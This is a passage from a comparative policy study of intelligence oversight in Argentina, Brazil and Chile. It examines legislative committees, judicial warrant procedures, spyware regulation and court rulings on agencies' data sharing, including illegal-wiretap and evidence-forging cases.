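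The officials presented a report on reserved spending and the outline of the intelligence plan. They said that the SIDE had not yet used its power to apprehend people (Ybarra, 2026, *Auguadra dijo que la SIDE ya trabaja en la seguridad del Papa*). Auguadra denied that the agency spied on opponents or journalists (Perfil, 2026, *El jefe de la SIDE debutó en el Congreso*). The SIDE later called the meeting positive and said it had handed over documents on its activities and spending (Ámbito, *La SIDE defendió el control de la Bicameral*).

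Peronist deputies had sent questions ten days earlier, 121 of them according to Política Argentina's *El titular de la SIDE deberá responder en el Congreso* (2026). They asked which plan was in force, how its aims had become orders to staff, what had happened to the previous Commission's objections, and how the SIDE was working with military intelligence. Pokorowski reports that the deputies left complaining that their questions had gone unanswered.

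The SIDE could fairly have said that three hours was too short to answer 121 questions properly, but it had ten days to reply in writing. The law probably helped it, because agencies must supply what the Commission asks for, and a list from one party's deputies is not clearly a request from the Commission.

The officials did tell legislators that Argentina faced no current terrorist threat from Islamist organisations or the far left. Eight months after defending Decree 941 as urgent, the SIDE had also apprehended nobody. These facts do not prove there was no emergency in December 2025, because threats pass and the decree also covers foreign spying, but a judge weighing the decree's urgency would want to know them.

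On 3 November the SIDE approved rules for its first public recruitment competition, and it reported 40,000 applications within 24 hours. Bertoia (2026), in *Reclaman que el jefe de la SIDE explique ante el Congreso*, writes that people had historically entered the agency through relatives or acquaintances. The competition is open to the public, but Auguadra sets the quotas, SIDE officials examine the candidates, and the agency can still take on retired staff or hire people for special projects. Critics also allege a purge of existing staff. That month the Commission's three Peronist deputies, Agustín Rossi, Rodolfo Tailhade and Ramiro Gutiérrez, who could not call a hearing themselves, asked Pareja to summon Auguadra and the head of the intelligence school, a retired colonel whom Auguadra had appointed in October.

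### Reserved funds

Reserved funds, which are left out of public accounts, need some secrecy because a published invoice could identify an informant. But the same secrecy also hides bonuses, political favours and purchases of surveillance equipment that an agency does not want to explain.

In July 2024, days after re-creating the SIDE, Milei issued an emergency decree that gave it another 100 billion pesos in reserved funds. The Chamber of Deputies rejected the decree in August and the Senate did the same in September, which repealed it. An intelligence committee could not have repealed it alone. Legislators objected to the sum, which was published in the official gazette, so neither chamber needed secret information to act.

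That helps explain why this decree fell and Decree 941 survived. A legislator who opposes extra secret money can vote no, but Decree 941 combined changes that some legislators wanted with others they disliked. Timing also mattered. According to El Cronista, Caputo's plan for Decree 941 was to use the summer recess to gain time and to give Karina Milei a strong position in the intelligence structure.

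The 2024 vote to reject the decree came about seven weeks after the money became available, and a rejection under Law 26.122 does not affect rights acquired while a decree was in force. Congress also learned nothing from the vote about what the SIDE had bought.

It also did not end the practice of increasing the agency's budget by decree. In 2026 the government used Emergency Decree 594 to add 49.3 billion pesos to the SIDE's budget of 97.1 billion, an increase of about half, and part of the new money went to reserved spending. Auguadra's report to the Commission in August is the proper channel for checking such money, since the Commission has a subcommittee on spending and its own auditors. It is not public whether the report listed purchases or only totals.

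### Brazil's long wait for weak rules

The CCAI first met on 21 November 2000 and worked without permanent rules for thirteen years. In 2001 the deputy Luiz Carlos Hauly proposed rules that would have given the committee half-yearly reports from ABIN and the power to declassify documents. In 2005 the committee adopted a weaker version for its own use. Because internal rules could not bind anyone else, that version required a chamber's board to approve requests for information. By 2013 Congress had three texts to choose from, and it passed the one with the fewest instruments of control, which was essentially the committee's 2005 version.

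The committee's busiest year was 2005, when it met thirteen times. A deputy had alleged that ABIN agents knew of donations from Colombian guerrillas to the governing Workers' Party, and both the opposition and the government had reason to attend. The average number of meetings fell after the 2013 rules gave the committee staff and an office. Gonçalves and Bedritichuk warn against reading too much into the decline, because the pandemic prevented any meeting in 2020, party politics changed after 2014, and meetings do not always involve oversight.

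Brazil's congressional intelligence oversight committee met seven times in 2023. Its last meeting that year was on 22 November, and it had not met again by 10 June 2024, according to an Agência Pública article that Brasil de Fato republished. Only the chair calls meetings. The chair at the time, Senator Renan Calheiros, held the post because he led the Senate's foreign affairs committee. In the same months, the Chamber of Deputies was defending Congress before the Supreme Court against a claim that it had failed to regulate spyware. The Chamber cited two laws and sixteen bills but did not mention that the committee had stopped meeting. There is little public reporting on the committee's work since then.

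Gonçalves and Bedritichuk propose five changes, all of which Congress could make by resolution, without the president's signature:

1. Agencies would have to answer the committee directly within 20 days. The rules would treat refusal or false information as an offence under existing law.
2. ABIN and the other main SISBIN bodies would send regular reports without waiting for a request.
3. Ministers and intelligence chiefs would appear every year, and the committee could summon ABIN's head.
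4. Party leaders would appoint most of fourteen members for two-year terms, in proportion to party strength. Members would elect their chair, and a rapporteur would draw up a work plan.
5. Members would take part in the Senate's hearing of the nominee to run ABIN.

The fourth is based on an observation from inside the committee. Half the members sit on the CCAI because they lead a majority or minority, or chair a foreign affairs committee, and they rarely have time for it. Legislators who sought a seat participate more.

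### What Chile's 2026 law adds

A select committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies reported on the organisation of the intelligence services in January 1993, before any law required the Chamber to examine them and when nobody outside the services supervised them. The Chamber's later committee, under the 2004 law, relied on the reports and background information it received.

Law 21.821, published in Diario Oficial de la República de Chile as *Fortalece y moderniza el Sistema de Inteligencia del Estado* (2026), gives Chile's legislative oversight committees more information. Both committees now learn the contents of three planning documents: a public National Intelligence Policy, a secret development plan that lasts up to five years, and a secret annual directive setting the year's specific objectives. Every quarter, they also learn how the agencies are carrying out these plans. The Chamber's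 committee also receives the yearly number of special procedures. The president must tell both committees as soon as possible after removing the ANI's director or deputy director.

Unlike Argentina's Commission, the Chilean committees will receive reports on the plans four times a year, even if no one has leaked them. This provides at least the formal part of what McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight. But the executive writes the reports, and the new article gives members no way to verify them, such as a right to inspect premises.

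The law's article on external control lists the Comptroller General (the state auditor), the courts and the Chamber of Deputies but omits the Senate, so the Senate's committee may serve more to receive information than to exercise control. All sessions are secret, and members who break that secrecy face punishment. The Comptroller's review of the ANI's decrees is also secret, and the ANI can carry out a decree before the review ends if the decree allows it.

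The law took effect too recently to have a record. Its test will be whether members compare one quarter's report with the last.

### What a committee could learn about software

Legislators can oversee a surveillance system without reading its source code, but they need to know what the agency bought, what data it feeds in, what categories the software sorts people into, who may run a search, and whether the system logs searches. The contract shows the purchase, the settings and manuals show the categories, and the log, if there is one, shows the searches.

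Brazil's CCAI is best placed to get information on AI surveillance, because its members can enter ABIN and look at files of any classification. They may consult secret documents but not copy them, which is enough to read a contract or watch an officer run a search. Argentina's Commission could trace spending on these systems through its spending subcommittee. Chile's committees may learn of a system before the agency has it, because the secret development plan must set out the capabilities the services need to build.

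They would learn much less from the number of special procedures. Chile's law counts four methods: intercepting communications, breaking into computer systems, bugging closed premises and searching them. An agency that runs face-matching software on images it already holds uses none of these. An authorised break-in counts as one procedure whether the computer holds one person's messages or a million people's records. The number of procedures could therefore stay flat for years while the services analyse far more people.

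No committee in the three countries is publicly known to have asked an agency how a program selects people. The closest case was in Brazil in 2023, the year of the scandal over First Mile, a phone-tracking tool that ABIN had used. Agência Pública found that the CCAI's members did not seek explanations from other public bodies, although many had bought the same tool. The members had leads to follow, because IP.Rec, a research institute in Recife, had already found more than 200 contracts, amendments and other official acts about spying tools from 2015 to 2021. In Argentina, the published summary of the 121 questions mentions the plan, the decree and the links between agencies but not software, though the full list may include a question about it.

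Committee members need some knowledge to ask good questions. Gonçalves and Bedritichuk cite Gill and Phythian's remark that intelligence officers learn to answer only the question they are asked. An official asked whether the agency spies on journalists could truthfully say no if no officer had opened a file on one, even while a program was collecting every post that criticised economic policy, including posts by journalists. A member who asked for the program's search terms would get a more useful answer.

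### Do committees lack powers or the will to use them?

Gonçalves and Bedritichuk argue that the CCAI acts only after scandals because its rules give members no effective tools, so members gain little by spending time on it. They treat the legislature as a principal that has delegated work to an agent that knows more than it does. On this view, regular reports, deadlines and penalties would make information easier to obtain, and members would then use it.

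They also report a rival explanation, that "intelligence does not win votes". Members cannot boast about secret work, they may make powerful enemies, and those in the governing coalition do not want to embarrass their own president. On this view, members would not use new powers.

The timing of committees' activity favours the second explanation. Brazil's CCAI was busiest when the allegation touched the governing party. Argentina's Commission set up an investigative subcommittee in April 2021, under a Peronist government. The *Dictamen de Comisión* of the Comisión Bicameral de Fiscalización de los Organismos y Actividades de Inteligencia presents the majority's findings on spying under the previous president, Mauricio Macri, under the title "El Estado mafioso" ("The mafia state"). In 2026 a governing-party chair summoned the SIDE's chief while their patrons were feuding. Research by Lemos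 and Power, which the Brazilian study cites, found more legislative oversight where governing coalitions were more mixed. Even the weak rules are partly a matter of will, since Brazilian legislators chose the weakest of three texts.

The fall in meetings after 2013 does not show what effect stronger powers would have, because the new rules gave the CCAI staff and an office but almost no new power over the agencies.

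Lousteau's Commission is the best evidence that political will is not enough. It had a willing chair, access to a secret plan and specific objections, yet the SIDE ignored it without consequence. The same happened to the Peronist deputies in August 2026. Political will explains fairly well when committees start work, but without a deadline or a penalty, even keen members get only what the agency chooses to provide.

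The reforms that look most promising do not depend on a majority choosing to act. They include Chile's quarterly reports and the yearly appearances that Gonçalves and Bedritichuk propose. None of the three countries' reforms would let a minority of members, say a third, require a written answer by a fixed date. A governing party has an obvious reason to oppose such a rule, though it might want one after losing an election.

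## Judicial warrants

A judge who must sign a warrant sees the plan before an operation begins and can refuse it, whereas a legislative committee usually learns of an operation after it has begun, if at all. The particularity requirement, that a warrant name the person, place or device it covers, prevents the warrant from authorising general surveillance.

An agency cannot tell people that it wants to tap their phones without defeating the purpose, so the judge has to challenge the agency's evidence as the other side would in an ordinary lawsuit.

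### A Chilean application, step by step

Suppose Chile's naval intelligence service believes that a foreign agent is buying documents from sailors, and it wants to read his messages. Under Law 21.821, in the text the Diario Oficial published, the information must be indispensable and unavailable from open sources. The service must then choose from four special procedures:

1. intercepting telephone, computer or radio communications, or post;
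2. breaking into a computer system, a network or any other technology that transmits, stores or processes data;
3. listening and recording in closed places, with sound or video, including planting the devices;
4. entering and searching closed places without the owner's permission.

The head of the service, or an officer with express authority, submits a written application to one of two Supreme Court justices. The full court picks the two by lot for two years and may renew each once, according to the Corte Suprema's *Auto Acordado que Regula la Tramitación de los Procedimientos Especiales* (2026), the procedural rules it adopted in June. The application must give the facts and purposes behind the request, the system, device or place involved, and the time needed. It must identify the people who may be affected or explain why the service cannot identify them. It must also show how the measure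 serves the intelligence system's objectives and why it is necessary and suitable.

The justice has 48 hours to decide, and a justice who misses the deadline through gross negligence commits a breach of duty. In urgent cases the justice can approve a request orally and write the ruling within the same 48 hours. The justice decides without a hearing for the person affected or anyone else. The ruling must give reasons, specify the means, and set a period of at most 90 days, which the justice can renew once for up to another 90.

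If the justice refuses, the head of the service can ask the same justice to reconsider. Nobody can contest an approval, because nobody outside the procedure knows about it. When the operation ends, the service must report this to the justice "as soon as possible". The rules do not require anyone to tell the person affected, even years later.

The Supreme Court's secretary keeps the requests and rulings, which only the designated justices, or the court's president when standing in for them, may read. The computer system must record who opens a file, and the court may not add the rulings to any public database of case law. Lawyers and legislators will therefore not find out what the justices accept as "indispensable". The yearly figure sent to the Chamber of Deputies' committee covers procedures carried out, so it will not show how many requests the justices refused.

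Chile's civilian intelligence agency, the ANI, can use special procedures and undercover agents only after its first class of officers finishes training. An earlier draft of the law let its director keep requesting warrants in the meantime, but the final version omits that clause.

### What changed from the appeals courts

Much of this procedure is older than the new law. The 90-day limit, the single renewal, the absence of a hearing and the agency's exclusive right to seek reconsideration were all in the 2004 law, as the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Ley 19974* (2004) shows. The main changes are these:

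| | 2004 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One of two judges in each appeals court | One of two Supreme Court justices |
| Military services | Could also apply through a military judge | Apply to the justices |
| Purposes | National security and protection from terrorism, organised crime and drug trafficking | The system's annual objectives and each service's own |
| Person affected | Ruling had to name them | Ruling names them if their identity is known |
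| Place or device | No express requirement | Ruling must identify it |
| Listening and recording | No limit to closed places | Closed places only |
| Physical entry and search | Not on the list | On the list |
| Time to decide | No deadline | 48 hours |

The change in the purposes a tap may serve may matter most. The old list was broad, since "national security" can cover a great deal, but Congress wrote it and anyone could read it. The annual objectives are in the secret directive sent to the legislative committees. A justice must now consider whether a tap serves goals that the executive sets and can revise during the year. The law does not specify whether the justices also receive the directive.

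As a safeguard, Congress also added an article that makes it a crime for intelligence staff to act for political, partisan or electoral purposes or to intervene in democratic debate, with penalties of roughly three to ten years in prison. A justice could rely on this article to refuse a wiretap on an opposition politician, even if the directive seemed to cover the wiretap.

The limit on listening to closed places, by contrast, narrows the warrant requirement. Read literally, the wording in force in 2010 required a service to get a judge's approval before hiding a microphone on a park bench. The new wording apparently does not, because a park is not a closed place.

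In *Oficio N° 76-2025* (2025), its comments on an earlier draft of the bill, the Supreme Court objected to a clause that would have let an agency alert a judge informally that a request was coming. The court argued that such contact would leave no record and that a judge should decide on the file alone. Congress dropped the clause. It also dropped two safeguards from that draft, a rule that agencies try other procedures before entering a building and a thirty-day deadline for reporting the end of an operation. The court had pointed out that the draft set no penalty for missing that deadline, and the final law includes neither a deadline nor a penalty.

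The court had also asked in 2023 how a ruling could identify its targets if the agency did not know who they were. The 2025 draft required the agency to explain why it did not know and to give specific reasons for its interest in them. The final law keeps only the first requirement. There are good reasons to allow unnamed targets, such as when an unidentified man uses a known phone. But the warrant is then specific only about the device, which is acceptable for a phone that one man carries and much less so for a server that thousands of people use.

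Moving the decision to two justices lets them see every request in the country, so they can notice when the same phone number appears twice. They may also have more standing than an appeals judge to refuse a general. But an agency now has only two people to persuade, for up to four years. The rules do not specify whether a service that one justice has turned down may apply to the other.

### Warrants in Argentina and Brazil

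The original 2001 version of Argentina's Law 25.520 required the intelligence secretariat to get a federal judge's written and reasoned permission before intercepting private communications, and to specify the phone numbers or electronic addresses. The judge had 24 hours to decide, and the agency could appeal a refusal. A tap could last 60 days and could be extended once for another 60. When the time ran out, the judge had to open a criminal case or order the recordings destroyed or returned. Chile's Supreme Court rules contain no such duty to destroy material.

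Argentina's more distinctive safeguard is that an office outside the intelligence agency carries out the taps. For years that office was part of the intelligence secretariat, which therefore handled taps for judges' criminal investigations as well as for its own work. The 2015 reform transferred the office to the public prosecutors and made it the only state body allowed to carry out interceptions that a judge had approved. In December 2015 President Mauricio Macri moved it to the Supreme Court by emergency decree. An agency that wants to listen to somebody therefore needs a judge's order and the cooperation of an office it does not control.

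This arrangement does not protect recordings after the office has made them. In 2017, television programmes broadcast calls between the former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner and her former intelligence chief Oscar Parrilli, recorded through a court-ordered tap on his phone. The arrangement also covers only surveillance that passes through the office. An agency can install spyware on a phone or intercept the signal with its own equipment without the office's help.

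Brazil goes further and gives its intelligence agency, ABIN, no power to tap phones. The constitution allows a judge to lift the secrecy of telephone calls only for a criminal investigation or prosecution. Law 9.296 of 1996, which implements that exception, lets police and prosecutors request a tap, but not ABIN. The judge can authorise one only if there are reasonable signs that the target took part in a crime punishable by imprisonment and there is no other means of proof. The judge must give reasons, or the tap is void. Each authorisation lasts 15 days, and the Supreme Court held in 2022 that a judge can renew it repeatedly if the reasons are good enough.

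Requiring wiretaps to be tied to a crime gives judges a standard for assessing requests, because police must describe an offence that may have occurred, not just a danger that may never arise, as intelligence officers do. The case may also go to trial, where a defence lawyer can challenge the warrant, which almost never happens with intelligence wiretaps.

The drawback is that Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, cannot lawfully listen to a foreign spy unless the police have a criminal case, which tempts it to work through the police. In Operation Satiagraha, a police investigation of the banker Daniel Dantas, ABIN agents took part informally and had access to intercepted material. In 2011 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, threw out the evidence because of ABIN's involvement.

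### Approval in the margin

A Brazilian judge approved wiretaps in breach of the country's strict law in the case that became *Escher et al. v. Brazil*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in July 2009. In 1999 a military police officer in the state of Paraná asked her to tap the phone of a farming cooperative connected with the Landless Workers' Movement, which campaigns for land reform. She approved the request by writing a few words in its margin and gave no reasons, although the 1996 law made a tap without reasons void. Shortly afterwards she approved a second request in the same way, for the line of another farmers' association.

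Almost every check that should have caught the error failed. The military police had no authority to investigate ordinary crimes of this kind. Nobody told the prosecutor's office while the taps were running, although the law lets prosecutors follow an interception so that they can catch such errors. National television aired extracts from the recordings, and the state's security secretary held a press conference about them.

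The Inter-American Court found that Brazil had violated the rights to privacy and freedom of association. It held that a judge's decision to allow a wiretap must set out the reasons for it and show that the judge weighed them, even though the person affected is absent. It also held that privacy covers both the content of a call and the record of who called whom, when, how often and for how long. The protection of call records matters well beyond wiretaps, because agencies can often get such records without a warrant.

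A judge who must give reasons can still copy the agency's wording without thinking, but the ruling leaves a document that a later court can test. In *Escher*, the lack of reasons in the margin was itself proof of the violation. Chile's new rules also require reasons, though a later court will see them only if someone first finds out that the warrant exists.

### A general, a judge and false names

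Chile's 2004 law required a reasoned ruling that named the target. Between 2016 and early 2018, the army's intelligence directorate, DINE, got around both requirements with the help of the judge who was supposed to enforce them.

One of its targets was Mauricio Weibel, a journalist who had reported on the army's misuse of reserved funds and written a book on the theft of money from a fund for military purchases. On 27 September 2017 the head of DINE, General Schafik Nazal, asked Juan Poblete, a judge of the Santiago appeals court, for permission to tap a phone. Nazal claimed that a Bolivian agent named Martha Condori Aruquipa was using it to gather strategic information about the army. The phone was Weibel's. Poblete ordered the tap on 12 October in a letter to the phone company that did not name the number's owner. The company tapped Weibel's calls from 27 November to 27 December.

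In its judgment of 2 July 2026, *Individualización de Audiencia de lectura de sentencia* (2026), the 7º Juzgado de Garantía de Santiago convicted both the general and the judge, Poblete, as co-perpetrators of repeated illegal interception and repeated falsification of public documents. It found that the general had not deceived Poblete, although the requests alone would suggest he had. Poblete never issued a reasoned ruling. He signed short secret letters to the phone companies and authorised the use of other people's names in them, which hid the targets' identities.

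Both men accepted the facts under a simplified procedure, so the facts were not tested at a full trial. Each received a five-year sentence, which the court replaced with intensive supervised release and a human rights course. LatAm Journalism Review's *Chilean court sentences former general and former judge over illegal surveillance of journalist* (2026) reports that investigators never found the security threats described in the requests.

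The judgment covers nine cases. Most of the targets had reported wrongdoing in the army. One was a sergeant-level officer whose complaint of forced labour had appeared in the press a few weeks earlier, and whose phone was in his mother's name. In another case, the targets had been in a romantic relationship.

A formal warrant requirement achieves little when nobody compares the documents. Over about fourteen months, Poblete three times approved taps on the phone of Rafael Harvey, an army captain who had reported irregularities. DINE attributed the number first to a Bolivian man, then to a former Chilean officer, and then to Martha Condori. On one day in September 2017, it attributed five phones to Condori in three separate letters.

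The false names also let DINE get around the time limit. Harvey's phone company recorded a tap from March to June 2017 and another from June to September, which used up the original 90 days and the renewal. DINE then asked again under a new name, and a third 90-day tap started in October. Applying the limit to each phone instead of each authorisation, with a register of numbers, would have stopped this.

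The phone companies could have noticed too. In August 2016 Poblete ordered Movistar to tap two numbers that he said were registered in a Bolivian woman's name. Movistar's own records listed one of them as belonging to an army communications office. A clerk comparing the order with the customer file would have seen the mismatch, but the law required companies to comply at once and did not require them to check.

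The process for ending a tap was no more reliable. Six days into the first tap on Harvey, DINE asked to stop it, having "ruled out" links to espionage, and Poblete ordered the company to end it immediately. The company's records show that the tap continued until 31 October, almost three months later.

Law 21.821 closes some of these gaps. Police who searched Poblete's flat in 2023 found boxes of secret interception requests and signed originals; the Supreme Court's secretary now keeps such papers. A warrant no longer counts as authorisation if the agency obtained it by deceit, coercion or bribery, or if the person using it knows it is plainly improper. Anyone who uses a special procedure without valid authorisation faces between five and fifteen years in prison. These rules should deter a future Nazal but would do less to expose one, because the justice still has no duty to check who owns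 a number and no outsider may read the file.

### The software that read messages

On 23 September 2017 Chilean police arrested eight leaders of the Mapuche, the country's largest indigenous people, and accused them of arson and conspiracy to commit terrorism. The case, Operation Hurricane, was based on messages in which the men appeared to plan attacks. The intelligence unit of the Carabineros, the militarised national police, claimed to have taken the messages from their phones. The main television channels broadcast the conversations, according to El Ciudadano's *Sentencing for Those Behind the Hurricane Case to Be Announced This Thursday* (2026).

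An appeals court judge in Temuco had authorised the surveillance under the intelligence law. The unit supposedly used a program called Antorcha ("torch"), created by Alex Smith, a civilian computer technician it employed. The Supreme Court freed the eight men in October. In January 2018 prosecutors dropped the case after forensic experts found that someone had put the messages on the phones after police seized them.

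The verdict came eight years later. On 9 January 2026 a court in Temuco convicted Smith and five Carabineros, including General Gonzalo Blu, the force's former intelligence director, of forging public documents and obstructing justice. It acquitted five members of the force's forensic laboratory. Prosecutors asked for prison terms ranging from seven years for the least involved to nineteen for Smith, and the court set 2 April as the date to announce the sentences. Fidel Tranamil, a Mapuche spiritual leader and one of the men falsely accused, complained that the officials with political responsibility never stood trial.

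Even a perfect warrant procedure could have produced the same result. The judge had to decide whether the police had good enough reasons to intercept these men's communications, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the program could intercept anything at all. A telephone company's records give some independent evidence that a call took place, but in this case the agency supplied the tool, the output and the explanation of how the tool had produced the output.

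Chile's new rules leave this mostly unchanged. A ruling must specify the means the agency will use, so a justice could insist on the name of a program and a description of how it works. But the rules do not require a test or give the justices a technical adviser. The only technical staff the rules mention look after the court's computer system and may not open the files.

The gap will grow as agencies use machine learning to transcribe, translate and summarise what they intercept. An agency asking for a second 90 days has to show that the first 90 produced something. If a program has mistranslated a joke as a threat, the justice will read the mistake as a finding about the suspect. The justice could catch it by asking to hear the original recording, without knowing how the program works.

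### Spyware and a law written for telephones

ADPF 1143, an action for the protection of fundamental constitutional guarantees, has been before Brazil's Supreme Court since December 2023. The Prosecutor General's Office asked the court to deal with Congress's failure to regulate spyware, meaning programs that secretly take control of a phone or computer. The case concerns public bodies' use of tools that secretly monitor personal devices such as phones and tablets.

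The federal government's lawyers sided with the Chamber of Deputies against the claim. Jorge Messias, then the solicitor general, argued that the claim had no basis and that the legislature was attentive to intelligence activities, Brasil de Fato reported. Justice Cristiano Zanin, who is handling the case, held a two-day public hearing in June 2024. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, counted 33 participants. It and InternetLab, another research centre, also filed a joint brief, *Constitutional Limits of Spywares* (2024).

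The case was still pending in July 2026, when the presidency of the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (the Brazilian lawyers' institute) proposed in *Ingresso como amicus curiae na ADPF 1143* (2026) that the institute join as a friend of the court. No ruling has been reported since.

The strongest argument that existing law is enough starts from Law 9.296, which covers communications through computer systems as well as telephone calls. Messaging apps now encrypt what people write, so a tap at the phone company yields very little. If a judge may order the police to intercept a conversation, the police need some way to do so, and reading messages on the phone itself may be the only one left. Other statutes let judges order access to stored messages and, since 2019, the recording of conversations in a room. Together, these laws touch most of what spyware does.

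A wiretap collects what two people say to each other from the day it starts. Spyware can also copy years of photographs, notes and deleted drafts, follow the phone's location, and switch on its microphone in a bedroom. No legislature has ever decided that the police may do all of this at once. A fifteen-day limit restricts how much the police can hear through a tap, but it does little to restrain a program that can copy the whole phone in an hour.

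Spyware also lets its operator change what is on the device. Operation Hurricane shows why that matters, since the police there only had to add text to phones they were holding. A law on remote intrusion would need to require operators to log each action and preserve an untouched copy of the data, which a law on telephone taps had no reason to do.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2008, when it struck down a state law that let a domestic intelligence service secretly search computers. The court recognised a separate right to the confidentiality and integrity of information systems, reasoning that existing protections for homes and communications did not cover everything a computer reveals. It allowed such searches only if a judge approved them and facts pointed to a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such as human life.

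Brazil's telephone interception law can probably authorise only the spyware functions that work like a tap. This limit is difficult to enforce because a judge cannot easily confirm that a program able to copy everything copied only the messages. Even a ruling entirely in favour of the police would not help ABIN, which has no right to request interceptions.

Chile's 2004 law already listed breaking into computer systems and networks among the procedures that require a judge's approval, and the 2026 wording extends this to any technology that stores or processes data. But the law sets no special conditions for such break-ins, the most invasive procedure on the list. The same 48 hours, 90 days and necessity test apply to tapping one phone and to breaking into a company that holds messages from half the country.

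The particularity rule would not prevent the second operation. The application would name the system, and the agency could describe the people on it as unknown. An application for a search that begins without a suspect would look the same. A justice could still refuse it as unnecessary, but neither the law nor the rules require the justice to limit which records in the system the agency may open. If a public body holds the same records, an agency can ask for them without applying to a judge.

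## Personal data that agencies obtain without a judge

Warrant rules cover interception, break-ins and searches, but they mostly leave out personal data that agencies get from other public bodies, companies or open sources (those anyone can access, such as newspapers and public social media posts). For example, a Chilean intelligence officer who wants to know what somebody earns and owns can ask a Supreme Court justice for permission to read that person's messages, or ask the tax service without a judge's approval.

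Public bodies are the richest source of personal data that agencies obtain without a judge, because people cannot refuse to give them information. A traveller has to show a passport, and a patient has to tell the hospital what is wrong. Companies know who pays for which phone number, and some sell surveillance services, such as the First Mile location tool that ABIN used.

Chile's new law lets its intelligence services use special procedures only when open sources fall short. This is sensible when an officer needs a single fact, such as a company's address, that doesn't justify tapping a phone. But the rule also encourages services to use open sources without limiting how much they may collect from them, or about whom.

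### SISBIN and the driving licences

Brazil's intelligence network, SISBIN, exists largely to move data between public bodies. Under Law 9.883, its members must give ABIN data and "specific knowledge" related to defending institutions and national interests, on terms the president sets by decree. SISBIN grew from 13 members at its start in 2002 to 48 by 2023, according to *O Novo Sisbin* (2024), ABIN's public guide to the network.

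In 2020 it became public that ABIN had requested the national driving licence records of 76 million people through Serpro, the federal data-processing company. The Ministry of Infrastructure at first agreed, according to the Brazilian law firm BMA. The Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB) challenged the transfer in the Supreme Court that June. According to its petition, *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental* (2020), the records held names, parentage, addresses, telephone numbers, vehicle details and a photograph of every driver. The ministry then withdrew its permission.

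ABIN's request for data on 76 million people was not based on suspicion of any particular person. If the agency had asked a judge to approve a search of their papers, the judge would have had to ask which of them it suspected, but an official approving a data transfer has no such duty.

The court continued the case after the ministry backed down. In the vote published as STF (2022), Justice Gilmar Mendes treated the case as a chance to limit data sharing between federal bodies and to define the right to informational self-determination, a person's say over who collects, uses and passes on data about them. The court allowed federal bodies to share personal data only for legitimate and specific purposes, and only as much as those purposes require.

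### Reasons for every transfer: ADI 6529

On 30 July 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a decree that required SISBIN's members to give ABIN data "whenever requested". Three months earlier he had told a cabinet meeting that the police, military intelligence and ABIN did not keep him informed, and that he was going to interfere. Before the decree took effect on 17 August, two opposition parties, the PSB and Rede Sustentabilidade, asked the Supreme Court to restrict the sharing rule in Law 9.883 in a case known as ADI 6529.

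On 13 August the court left the rule standing but narrowed what it could mean. At least six of the eleven justices supported the interim order, according to Brasil de Fato (2020). Justice Edson Fachin quoted its terms a week later, in a vote that appeared online as Fachin (2023):

1. SISBIN's members may supply data to ABIN only when there is a proven public interest, and never to serve personal or private interests.
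2. Every decision to request data must state its reasons, so that a court can review it.
3. Even when there is a public interest, members may not use the sharing rule to pass on telephone communications data or any other data that the constitution lets only a judge release.

The government also had to keep electronic records of who opened the material, according to Alessandro Molon, who led the PSB in the Chamber of Deputies.

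Justice Fachin warned of "mechanisms typical of a police state", Congresso em Foco reported, and Justice Cármen Lúcia, who was handling the case, called illegal snooping by the state a very serious offence. In her vote on the merits, Cármen Lúcia (2021) explained why the timing of the reasons matters by quoting the jurist Celso Antônio Bandeira de Mello. He argued that if officials had to explain themselves only after somebody sued, they could invent their motives, and no judge could tell whether they had really weighed those motives.

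The third condition leaves unclear which data require a judge's authorization. The two parties had asked the court to name tax and bank data, police inquiries, and the databases of the federal revenue service and the financial intelligence unit. The order, as Fachin quoted it, named only telephone communications and left the rest to general wording. Brasil de Fato reported that all of the listed data now needed a judge's authorization, but an ABIN lawyer could still argue that the order does not cover some of it.

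The requirement to give reasons has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to read them. The parties could sue over a published decree, but they cannot sue over thousands of secret requests, so the person most likely to object is the official who holds the data. Before the ruling, the decree required that official to provide data "whenever requested". Since the ruling, the official can lawfully refuse a request that gives no reasons.

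The ruling did change the formal rules. In September 2023 the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced SISBIN's main decree. Under the new decree, ABIN may ask members for documents only if it states its reasons and gives due regard to the public interest. In its guide, ABIN also promises digital platforms that make exchanges easier to trace. The public cannot check whether officers give real reasons or repeat a stock formula, because the requests are secret.

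The same decree widened the network by creating a class of "federated" members for states and municipalities. The 1999 law already allowed states to join by agreement, but none had formally done so because no rule explained how. The parties in ADI 6529 had wanted the court to exclude such bodies from the sharing rule entirely. The 1999 law requires the government to consult Congress's oversight body, the CCAI, before a state joins, which gives the CCAI a chance to ask what data the state would bring.

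### A dossier of public facts: ADPF 722

A week after its order in ADI 6529, the Supreme Court dealt with a report that could have been compiled largely from public information. A Justice Ministry secretariat that belonged to SISBIN had produced the report on 579 federal and state security officers, whom it linked to an anti-fascist movement, and three university professors. The report contained names, photographs and social media addresses, and the ministry had shared it with other public bodies, Brasil de Fato reported. Rede Sustentabilidade brought the case, known as ADPF 722.

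On 20 August 2020 the court ordered the ministry to stop producing and sharing such reports at once. It confirmed that position in May 2022, ruling this kind of monitoring unconstitutional. Justice Nunes Marques, a Bolsonaro appointee, dissented, finding no proof that the ministry had violated the rights in question (Nunes Marques, 2022).

The dissent shows that an intelligence report is not unlawful merely because it names people. The ministry could legitimately investigate whether armed police officers were planning a mutiny, for example, and would have to name them. But it selected these people for their politics. If the majority had accepted that the state may freely collect publicly available facts, it would have had little to object to, since photographs and social media addresses are among the most public kinds of personal data. The majority objected to the state listing people for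 a political opinion they could lawfully hold.

ADPF 722 therefore also restricts open-source intelligence work, but a court can enforce that limit only if it learns that a dossier exists. In this case, the dossier became known within weeks.

### The judge who disappeared from Chile's bill

The new article 5 bis of Chile's intelligence law, as published in the Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, requires every body of the state administration, and every company or entity in which the state has a stake, to hand over "without delay" whatever information and personal data the head of an intelligence service requests. The article does not require the head to give reasons, name a person or limit the number of people covered, so a service could apparently ask for a whole register.

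The body that holds the data can refuse to hand it over only if the information is secret and giving it to the intelligence service could harm national security or the national interest. It cannot refuse out of concern for the people in the files. If it does refuse, the head of the service can take the dispute to the minister responsible for that service, who must get a report from the body that refused before deciding.

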